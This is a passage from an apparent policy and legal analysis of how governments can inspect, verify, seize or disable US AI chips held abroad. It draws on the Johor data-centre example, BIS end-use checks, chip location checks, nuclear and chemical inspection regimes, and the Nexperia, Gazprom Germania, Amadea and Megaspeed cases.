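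Companies reacted faster than governments. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays a Korean report that Nvidia had told the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told buyers in the region that they could not fill existing orders, some operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips, and banks put loans on hold. AIAIAI.FYI, summarising the same analysis, puts the AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion. All this happened within about two weeks, long before any licence deadline. Several of the reports are second-hand, but they make economic sense, since lending to a data centre that cannot get replacement chips is risky.

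A state cannot enforce this claim if it doesn't know where the chips are. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, several hundred times the power of the Johor cluster. They cite trade statistics in which China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Smuggling doesn't explain all of that gap, because China counts goods by where they were made, Taiwan counts them by where it sends them, and the category includes ordinary servers. But servers that passed through Indonesia and Malaysia had average prices of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contained AI chips. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft's study, told Rogelberg that smugglers will probably shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe as Southeast Asia becomes harder to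 use.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle part of the dispute over renting. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed 369 to 22 in January 2026, would add remote access to the activities that Commerce may control under the 2018 statute. BIS would then no longer have to describe a change of tenant as a transfer of the chip. The act would not resolve the objection under international law, because a state cannot expand its jurisdiction over foreigners by passing a clearer statute.

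Other chip bills have moved faster. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to attach three of them to the annual defence bill. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) attributes the lawmakers' support partly to bipartisan criticism of Huang and of Nvidia's compliance with export law.

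Negotiators released the defence bill's text on 8 December. Techkoll lists the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act as its export measures, and expects a vote within days. The Remote Access Security Act is not on that list, and on 4 December Nanos and colleagues still counted it among forthcoming legislation. Unless Congress adds it, a licence for the Johor rental will still depend on the argument that a chip can be transferred without moving or changing owners.

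## Inspecting a data centre in another country

BIS can require a licence for the Johor rental, but it also has to find out whether the 2,000 chips are still in the building and who is using them. It can ask the companies involved, though a company that is breaking the rules may lie, so at some point US officials may want to inspect the machines in person.

### Why the host state has to agree

Even if US export law applies to a B200 chip in Johor, a US officer cannot go there to enforce it without Malaysia's consent. Comparing serial numbers with a licence counts as enforcement, so the officer needs that consent even if the data centre's operator agrees to the visit.

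The operator's invitation may therefore not be enough, because it waives only the company's own right to keep visitors out. Malaysia still has the right to decide which governments act on its territory. Many governments tolerate discreet visits to willing companies, but Switzerland is stricter. Article 271 of its criminal code makes it an offence to perform official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without authorisation. The penalty is up to three years in prison, and the company's cooperation is not a defence.

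A host state can agree to a single visit, usually after a request from the other state's embassy. It can also agree to a procedure for later visits, as China did in a 2004 exchange of letters with the United States, under which China's commerce ministry arranges the visits. Trade agreements can also include promises to cooperate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 describes agreements that require several countries to align with US export controls and coordinate on enforcement. Malaysia signed such an agreement in October 2025, but a promise to coordinate is vague and probably does not allow a US officer to enter a building in Johor without further permission.

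Malaysia could also send its own inspectors under Malaysian law and share what they find. (If the servers belonged to a foreign embassy, even Malaysian officers might have to stay out.)

A claiming state can pressure a reluctant host by threatening to withhold something the host wants. For years China stopped US inspectors from examining the firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law to bar such companies from US exchanges if China kept the inspectors out for three years in a row. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and that autumn the inspectors went through the files of two audit firms in Hong Kong. The United States had no right to enter the firms' offices, but it controlled access to its stock exchanges, and China wanted its companies to stay listed there.

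### How a US end-use check works

BIS uses similar pressure to get its own officials into foreign companies for visits it calls end-use checks. In a pre-licence check, officials test whether the buyer is genuine before the goods leave. In a post-shipment verification, they check afterwards that the goods are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as promised.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) describes how BIS checks exported goods abroad. A BIS specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments and proposes a check. Once the check is approved, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and BIS arranges a date with the US embassy and the host government. BIS usually sends an export control officer, who is posted at an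 embassy or consulate, but it can also send a special agent or a visiting team. At the site, the officer looks for the goods, asks how the company uses them, collects evidence and writes a report. In a data centre this would probably mean counting servers, reading serial numbers and asking to see customer records.

The officer then recommends a rating. "Favorable" means the company is complying with the licence and the regulations, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, such as missing goods. If the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company would not cooperate or did not exist at the address, the rating is "unverified". Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. Officers failed to complete a check more than twice as often as they found signs of a violation.

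In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, all but 54 after shipment. Officers posted abroad carried out about 88% of the checks. BIS had only around ten such officers in the early 2020s, and it requested 40 more in its fiscal 2027 budget, according to Mondaq.

A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), looked at China and Hong Kong. From fiscal 2020 to 2024, BIS opened 642 post-shipment verifications there, or roughly one for every 14,600 of the about 9.3 million exports US companies sent. That ratio exaggerates the problem, because most exports are harmless and BIS targets risky ones. Follow-up was a bigger problem, as the auditors found 99 checks still open in BIS's case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, and 38 of the rest had been open for more than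 a year. BIS managers learned of this from the auditors. In 13 cases, BIS had not put companies with unsatisfactory results on its internal watch list, so their next orders might have escaped extra scrutiny.

An officer who reaches the site can still be deceived. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men, one of them a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, the conspirators set out thousands of non-working dummy servers for inspectors to find. Counting boxes would not have exposed the dummies, so an officer would have had to switch machines on and check the chips' identities electronically.

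### What happens when the host blocks a check

A government can stop a check without refusing it by never agreeing to a date or by allowing too little time. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce official, recalled that China's commerce ministry sometimes gave BIS only half a day, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022).

BIS responded in October 2022 with a timetable, which JD Supra explains. If officials have not been able to carry out a check within 60 days of BIS's request, BIS starts the process of adding the company to its Unverified List. Once the company is listed, suppliers cannot use licence exceptions for it. They must also get a signed statement from it about who will use the goods and how, even for goods that need no licence. If the host government blocks the check for another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. A company that would have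 welcomed the inspectors can therefore begin to lose its US supplies after about four months because its government blocked the check.

Kurland (2024), a BIS enforcement official, told a Senate committee that the agency had put 63 parties on the Unverified List in 2023. It listed 31 of them, all in China, because they had not scheduled checks in time. Post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, which began days before BIS announced its timetable for checks. This suggests that Beijing preferred allowing visits to having more parties listed, although BIS may also have asked for more visits.

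Whether the 60-day deadlines still apply is less certain. The export regulations allow BIS to list a company because its government persistently blocks checks, and the May 2026 audit still describes nomination to the Unverified List as the next step after an unverified rating. But the two deadlines come from a memorandum signed by an official of the previous administration, and BIS could relax them without changing a regulation.

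### Conditions that come with the chips

A supplier can also bargain for security and access before shipping the chips. The buyer wants the hardware and may accept terms that it would reject after delivery.

The January 2026 rule on chips for China, which covers the Nvidia H200 and similar models, relies heavily on such terms. To get a case-by-case review, an exporter has to list remote users, show that the recipient checks its customers, and describe the physical security of the Chinese site, as Baker McKenzie explains. If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the recipient will not, without BIS's agreement, share the weights of models trained on the chips with users not listed in the application. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States has to test a sample from each shipment before export. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License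 Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns that the certifications are themselves a legal risk for exporters.

None of these terms requires the Chinese site to admit US officials. BIS can attach further conditions to a particular licence, but a visit would still need cooperation from China's commerce ministry. The testing happens in the United States, and the other terms require only paperwork. The terms are therefore easy to enforce against an American exporter that signs a false certificate, but much harder to enforce against a Chinese recipient that changes its customers a year later, except by refusing it more chips.

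In the United Arab Emirates, the US government has relied more on American companies at the site. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group, along with an assurance agreement the companies had developed with both governments. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) describes a Microsoft seat on G42's board, deeper audits, the use of Microsoft's cloud platform and G42's retreat from its ties with Huawei. The agreement's full text is not public. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters in 2024 that Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments. That would make Microsoft responsible for enforcing the contract, and the US government could put pressure on Microsoft at home.

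The US licence for chips at a Microsoft-run site in the Emirates restricted access for staff from countries under a US arms embargo and from organisations on the Entity List. This condition limits whom Microsoft can admit but gives BIS no right to enter. However, Microsoft controls entry to the site, and BIS can penalise it in the United States for breaching the condition.

The agreements of May 2025 were much larger. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and Emirati imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, as well as more than $80 billion of AI investment between Saudi Arabia and the United States. In July 2025 the governments were still working out the security measures. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300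 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements that it did not publish in detail. BIS's annual report mentions only commitments to keep the exports consistent with US national security.

| Arrangement | What is public | Entry to the site | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 rule for China | The certifications | Exporter describes site security; no general right for US officials | BIS can penalise the exporter and refuse more licences |
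| Microsoft–G42 agreement | An outline | Not public | Microsoft can seek damages in London |
| Licence for Microsoft's UAE site | Some conditions, second-hand | Limits on staff from embargoed countries and listed organisations | BIS can penalise Microsoft or withdraw the licence |
| 2025 deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Size and general aims | Not public | Terms not public; BIS can stop later shipments |

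Without the texts, outsiders can't tell whether a US officer could visit the Abu Dhabi campus at short notice. The *War on the Rocks* article recommends that future deals let US auditors review access logs and require automatic cuts to a partner's computing power if restricted companies or staff gain access. Those terms would be stronger than any the governments have published so far. The United States could enforce them most easily where an American company runs the site.

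### Records and reports from the chips

A government can check some facts without sending inspectors abroad, by ordering a US operator to hand over its records or by making reporting a condition of supply. In the November 2026 rule, for example, the exemption for US-headquartered groups depends on reports from whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, as Morrison Foerster explains.

The Chip Security Act would add a register of chips and checks on their location. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) lists it among the chip measures in the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, is a detailed version for the House bill. It would let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of each advanced chip abroad, and require anyone who designs, makes, sells or guards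 the chips to supply the information. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would need the equivalent of ten more employees to carry out an earlier version. With so few extra staff to check such a register, BIS would depend largely on what companies told it.

Within a year, exported AI chips would also need a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether somebody has diverted them. The mechanism could be a periodic on-site audit, a periodic statement from a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for, or an electronic location check. Commerce could choose different methods for different regions and companies. Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a block on use outside a given area or physical changes to the hardware. Commerce would also have to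 work out how the rules would apply in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits may be predictable, which would give a company time to move incriminating equipment. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and Commerce could address it by requiring some random visits. Predictability would matter less for a location check, because a computer can repeat it every hour. Rehman also wants the register to be compulsory.

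The check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its answer with a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second. If the answer comes back after one millisecond, the signal has covered at most 200 km there and back, so the chip is within 100 km of the landmark. A landmark in Singapore could confirm that a chip is in or near Johor. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away than it is by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key or moving the chip's signing function.

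The chips that INF Tech was reportedly renting in Indonesia in November 2025 would have passed a location check, because they were in the right country. Location checks can expose smuggling, but they don't show who is using the chips, so enforcing the rental rule still depends on the operator's records.

Accounts conflict on whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, said staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. In December 2025 it had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that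 lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country they are in. Customers choose whether to install it, so a smuggler would not. Foster plans a stricter bill under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and software would verify the licence before a chip could connect.

China has treated location reporting as a security threat. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. A location check is easier to defend legally than a visit, because no official enters the country and the buyer can agree to the check in the sales contract. The host can still forbid companies on its territory to respond to location checks. If a US rule made chips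 unusable without a response, the data centre would then have to break the host's law or lose the use of its chips.

### Remote searches by police

Police can also try to search a foreign server from their own country. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview, recorded the passwords they typed and used them to download files from servers in Russia. A US judge accepted the evidence. Russia's security service considered the download a crime on Russian territory and in 2002 opened a case against one of the agents.

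The dispute resembles the one over Microsoft's emails in Dublin, since the officer and the data were in different countries. But the FBI's own agents obtained the data, rather than ordering a company to produce it, which brings the case closer to an official search of the building. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on computer crime, lets police in one member state obtain data stored in another if the data is public or if a person with lawful authority to disclose it agrees voluntarily. States disagree about what else is allowed. A regulator who wanted to search a cluster remotely would be safest with the consent of both the operator and the host state.

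### How nuclear and chemical inspectors get in

Treaties offer the most dependable access, because the host state agrees in advance to let inspectors in and has to make companies on its territory cooperate. The two most developed inspection systems are those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

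Under a standard IAEA safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors compare the state's records with what they count and measure, and they use seals and cameras to monitor sites between visits. A later model agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives them access to more places, including some where the state has declared no nuclear material. The OPCW inspects chemical plants that governments have declared. Any member state can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state.

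| Inspection | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| Routine IAEA visit, most facilities | 1 week |
| Routine IAEA visit, plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 24 hours |
| Additional Protocol access | 24 hours, or 2 hours in some cases when inspectors are already at the site |
| OPCW visit to a plant handling Schedule 2 chemicals (moderate risk) | 48 hours |
| OPCW visit to a plant handling Schedule 3 chemicals (widely used in industry) | 120 hours |
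| OPCW challenge inspection | 12 hours before the team enters the country |

The IAEA may also make some routine visits without notice, choosing them at random.

Both systems let a state reject individual inspectors in advance. A state can abuse this right, and in September 2023 Iran excluded about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. Refusing the whole inspection is a breach. In 1993 North Korea refused to let the IAEA into two sites where the agency suspected there was undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea then announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA's board reported it to the UN Security Council. The inspectors never forced their way in, and any penalty for the breach depended on other governments.

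Challenge inspections have stricter rules on paper. The inspected state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The state can limit what inspectors see through "managed access", for example by covering equipment, logging off computers or letting inspectors enter only some rooms, which they pick at random. No member is known to have requested such an inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, possibly because governments fear retaliation or do not want to reveal the intelligence behind an accusation. The US law implementing the convention also weakens the rule against refusal by allowing the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

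Declarations and random checks would transfer well to data centres. Suppose the Johor operator declares 2,000 serial numbers but has secretly sold 100 of the chips. If an inspector picks 60 numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that all 60 are there is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The inspector would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip after checking only 3% of the cluster. This works only if the inspector can verify each chip's identity electronically, since a dummy server with the right sticker would otherwise pass.

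Managed access would also be useful, because a tenant's code and model weights may be worth more than the chips, and an inspector could confirm serial numbers and power use without opening the tenant's files. Notice would have to be short, however. The 2,000 chips fit in about 250 servers, which a determined owner could load onto a few lorries within the 120 hours' notice that some chemical plants get.

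Verifying how the tenant has used the chips would be harder. Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find on a swab years later, but a chip that trained a prohibited model last month looks the same as one that ranked videos. Inspectors would need logs that the operator cannot alter, or monitoring equipment that stays at the site between visits, as the IAEA's cameras do. Nuclear and chemical inspectors also work for international organisations, so a host can accept them more easily than officers of a rival government.

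### What this allows in Johor

For the Johor cluster, BIS would probably ask Malaysia to approve a post-shipment verification, and Malaysia could insist that one of its own officials attend. If Malaysia kept postponing the visit, BIS could put the Singapore company that owns the servers on the Unverified List. The listing would put pressure on a company that has no power over Malaysian policy, but it would also give Malaysia reason to worry about losing future data centre investment.

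A successful visit would show that the chips were there, but not whether the tenant had sublet some of them. The US operator's logs might show subletting if the new users had separate accounts. For this cluster, a visit would add less information than the records that can already be obtained.

YTL's AI cloud in Johor is a harder case if it has no US operator. BIS could ask Nvidia and the server maker where the machines went, and a location check could confirm that they were still in the area, but only YTL would know who rented them. Malaysia could require YTL to keep customer records, and Malaysian inspectors could check them and share the results with BIS. Malaysia would probably accept this more readily than regular visits by American officers, but BIS would have to trust the inspectors.

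## Seizing, taking over or disabling hardware

If a visit to Johor showed that the tenant had sublet 500 chips without a licence, a government might want to take the machines away or stop them from working. The law distinguishes between several acts that people tend to call "seizing" the hardware. Confiscation transfers ownership to the state. A freeze leaves the machines with their owner but forbids dealings in them. A takeover puts somebody else in charge of the company, which still owns the machines. Disabling makes the machines useless, although the owner keeps them.

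| Act | Who can do it | Usual procedure | Owner's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confiscation | Host state; a claiming state only with the host's help | Court order after an offence, or expropriation by law or decree | Defence in court, compensation claim, investment arbitration |
| Freeze | Host state; other states can bind their own nationals | Sanctions listing, or a court order during a case | Request for delisting, court challenge |
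| Takeover | State where the company is incorporated | Trusteeship, ministerial order or court-appointed directors | Appeal in that state's courts, investment arbitration |
| Disabling from afar | Supplier or operator with access; a state can order them to act | Lockout, or an end to updates, parts and support | Contract claim or injunction |

A freeze can stop a cluster from earning anything. EU sanctions law forbids the owner of frozen "economic resources" to use them to obtain money, goods or services, including by hiring them out. A sanctioned company could keep its servers in Frankfurt but could not rent them out. The US president can likewise block foreign property within US jurisdiction, but the main US sanctions statute lets him confiscate it only in connection with armed hostilities or an attack on the United States. The US Entity List cuts a company off from new supplies but leaves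 it free to run the machines it already has.

### What the host can do

Malaysian officers can enter the Johor building, cut the power and remove the servers if Malaysian law gives them a ground. A breach of US law is not enough. In November 2026 the trade ministry repeated that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). Importing AI chips needs no permit, but exporting US-made ones without a permit breaks the Strategic Trade Act, and lying to customs about them is a serious offence under the Customs Act. Customs officers can seize goods involved in such offences, and an owner who does not claim them within a month can lose them.

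In July 2021, police in Miri, Malaysia, used a steamroller to crush 1,069 bitcoin-mining machines that they had seized from people who were stealing electricity. No foreign government objected, and the owners had no investment treaty to invoke. The owner of 2,000 B200 AI chips would have better legal representation to contest a seizure.

Destroying a cluster is easier than using it. A host state that wanted to keep the Johor chips running would need passwords, engineers, spare parts and the tenants' cooperation, all of which the companies control. Germany and the Netherlands faced similar problems in other industries, and each took control of a company instead of its equipment.

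### Gazprom Germania

Gazprom Germania was a Berlin company through which Russia's Gazprom controlled gas storage sites and trading firms in Germany and elsewhere. At the end of March 2022, five weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Gazprom passed it to little-known Russian owners, who ordered its liquidation. The transfer needed the German economy ministry's approval, which nobody had obtained. On 4 April the ministry used the Foreign Trade and Payments Act to appoint the Federal Network Agency, Germany's energy regulator, as the company's trustee for up to six months. The owners kept title to their shares, but the agency took over their voting rights and could dismiss managers and give them orders.

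Russia retaliated on 11 May by imposing sanctions on Gazprom Germania and most of its subsidiaries, cutting off their Russian gas. The companies then had to buy replacement gas at far higher prices to honour their contracts. In June the German government arranged a loan of about €10 billion and placed the trusteeship under an energy security law that let it last longer. In November it reduced the old shareholders' capital to zero and bought new shares, which made Germany the sole owner. The ministry said the company would otherwise have faced insolvency.

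The trusteeship kept the storage sites working, but it became a nationalisation within eight months because the trustee could run the company but could not replace its main supplier at an affordable price. A trustee running an AI cloud would depend similarly on Nvidia. Owners can challenge these orders in court, though they may have little chance of winning. Russia's Rosneft sued after Germany put its refinery holdings under trusteeship, and the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company in March 2023.

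### Nexperia

The Dutch government took a milder step with Nexperia, a Nijmegen company that makes simple chips for much of the car industry. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, has been on the US Entity List since December 2024. Dutch officials feared that Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive, was moving technology and production out of Europe. On 30 September 2025 the economy minister issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 emergency law that no minister had used in this way before. Nexperia could keep producing, but for up to a year the minister could block or reverse decisions that threatened its future in Europe. The day before the order, BIS had published its 50% ownership rule, which would have cut Nexperia off from American supplies.

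Nexperia's own managers meanwhile went to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes about how companies are run. Within a week, the court suspended Zhang, appointed an independent director with a deciding vote and placed nearly all the shares under a trustee.

On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged roughly 70% of the company's chips. Carmakers warned that they would run short of chips within weeks, and Honda cut production. China began to grant exemptions in November, and the minister suspended his order on 19 November. The court's measures stayed in place because they had a separate legal basis. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full inquiry into the company and kept Zhang suspended.

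Wingtech took the dispute to Chinese courts, where it is claiming 8 billion yuan from Nexperia and other defendants for carrying out, or helping to enforce, "discriminatory restrictive measures", according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law allows such claims. A court in Dongguan then froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets, along with Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Nexperia said the freeze would not affect daily operations, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* reports.

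In November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million for refusing, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), an account of the company's filings in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China. By then its shares had lost more than 70% of their value in the year, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials are looking for buyers for a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. The officials deny planning to split the company, though Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations.

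In practice, the two countries' courts have already divided control of the company. The Enterprise Chamber controls the shares and the European management, and it could probably collect a penalty from Wingtech's property in the Netherlands, but it cannot enforce its orders at the factory in Dongguan. A state that took over a cloud company with data centres in five countries should expect the same result. It would control the sites on its own soil, but it would control sites abroad only where the governments and local managers accepted the new directors.

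### Compensation and arbitration

States may expropriate foreign-owned property, but customary international law requires a public purpose, fair procedure, no discrimination and compensation. States have long disagreed about how much compensation they owe. The United States has demanded "prompt, adequate and effective" payment since the 1930s, while the UN General Assembly called for "appropriate" compensation in 1962. Most investment treaties now require fair market value.

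Only some losses count as expropriation. A state whose court confiscates servers as a penalty for smuggling normally owes the owner no compensation, provided the court acts in good faith and treats foreigners and locals alike. But a measure that destroys most of an investment's value can be expropriation even if the owner keeps the title. A trusteeship of a few months would be hard to call expropriation, whereas reducing a shareholder's capital to zero comes much closer. The host state can argue that the company was already worthless, or rely on a treaty exception for essential security.

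An investor covered by a treaty can usually take the host state to international arbitration without waiting for its own government to act. (The Belgian shareholders in *Barcelona Traction* had no such right.) Wingtech has threatened a claim against the Netherlands under that country's investment treaty with China. Tribunals are slow, and they usually award money and seldom order a state to return property. Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips's oil projects in 2007, a tribunal awarded the company about $8.7 billion in 2019, and most of it remained unpaid years later. Unlike oil in the ground, AI chips such as the B200 don't keep their value over twelve years, so arbitration can compensate the owner of a seized AI cluster but will almost never return the cluster while it is still worth having.

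### The Amadea and the order from abroad

A claiming state can ask its own court for an order against property abroad and then ask the host state to carry it out. The United States did this with the Amadea, a yacht worth about $300 million that reached Lautoka, Fiji, in April 2022. US prosecutors said it belonged to Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian under US sanctions, and that people running it had broken those sanctions by paying its bills through US banks.

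A judge in Washington issued a seizure warrant on 13 April. The warrant had no force in Fiji, so the US government asked Fiji for legal assistance. Fiji's prosecutors first got a court order to keep the ship in port and then asked the High Court to register the American warrant, which it did on 3 May. Fijian police boarded the ship with FBI agents. The company that held title to the ship said the real owner was another Russian, Eduard Khudainatov, who was not under US sanctions. The Fijian judges left the question of ownership to the American courts. On 7 June Fiji's Supreme Court removed the last obstacle to the ship's departure, noting how much it was costing the country, and a new crew sailed it away the same day.

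A New York judge ruled in March 2025 that Khudainatov had no standing to claim the yacht, and the government put it up for auction that summer. By then the United States had paid for more than three years of upkeep at several hundred thousand dollars a month.

US law would allow a similar attempt on the Johor chips. Federal courts can order the forfeiture of property abroad, and the 2018 export statute provides for forfeiture of goods involved in a violation. But Malaysian law generally bars legal assistance to other countries if the conduct would not be a crime in Malaysia. Lying to a server supplier would probably qualify as fraud there, but renting out chips without an American licence would not be a crime. A US request based only on the November 2026 rental rule would therefore probably fail.

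### Prosecutions over diverted servers

Most criminal cases over AI servers have focused on people and money, and the machines have usually gone before the police arrive. In the US case over dummy servers, for example, the real ones had allegedly reached China. But American agents have seized some chips at home. In December 2025, prosecutors in Texas announced that they had taken more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash from a smuggling network, before some of the chips could leave the United States.

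Singapore has brought the largest set of cases in the region. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) describes charges against three companies of the Aperia Group, a fourth firm and several executives. Prosecutors say that between November 2023 and February 2025 Aperia executives told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers it was buying. Some of the servers then went to Malaysia. The police barred anyone from disposing of a house worth about S$55 million and seized S$1 million from bank accounts.

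In November 2026 Singapore charged a fifth person, who had held senior posts at two firms that bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. Each of his 41 charges carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of S$500,000 or both, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each server held eight chips, as is common, the firms bought more than 7,000 chips. The reported seizures include none of them. Singapore could freeze the alleged profits because they were in Singapore, but it would have needed Malaysia's help to recover the servers.

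### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the closest real case to the Johor example. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, has an office in Iskandar Puteri, Johor, and puts its own servers and chips in data centres it rents (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). A letter from the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) accuses Megaspeed of diverting American chips to China and describes it as a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese company that the letter says is government-owned. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

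US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In June 2025, American and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed its former chief executive, as AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, and the US Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

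On 23 November 2026 BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies to the Entity List. The listing covers everything subject to US export law, with a presumption that BIS will refuse a licence. BIS acted on much less than a prosecutor would have to prove. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS relied on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not find that any diversion had happened.

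The listing took no chips from Megaspeed, but the company is losing the data centres that house them. *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports that the data centre owner DayOne contacted its lenders the day after the listing and is ending its contracts with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, which had rented 18 megawatts from it in Malaysia. *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (Faisal, 2026) gives DayOne's deadline as 90 days and describes DayOne as the second landlord to cut ties. At two kilowatts a chip, including cooling and other equipment, 18 megawatts could power about 9,000 B200s, though nobody has published how many chips Speedmatrix keeps there.

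Eviction carries a risk for Washington, because officials can find the servers as long as they are running in a known building. Once Speedmatrix has to move them and few reputable landlords will take them, it has more reason to sell them, perhaps to a buyer who would smuggle them. Whether they stay in Malaysia would then depend on Malaysian customs, which can refuse an export permit.

Neither Singapore nor Malaysia has taken the machines. Singapore's prime minister said that his country was investigating only breaches of Singapore law. Its investigators had questioned the former chief executive and released her because they found no basis for a prosecution. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that they also complained of receiving "limited information or assistance" from the United States. Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November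 that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, and its prime minister said on 13 November that neither Washington nor Singapore had made a formal request. On 14 November, the home minister said that police had been looking into alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026). He would not say whether they had found evidence. If Malaysia's prime minister was right, the United States had not yet made a formal request, which was the first step in the Amadea case in Fiji.

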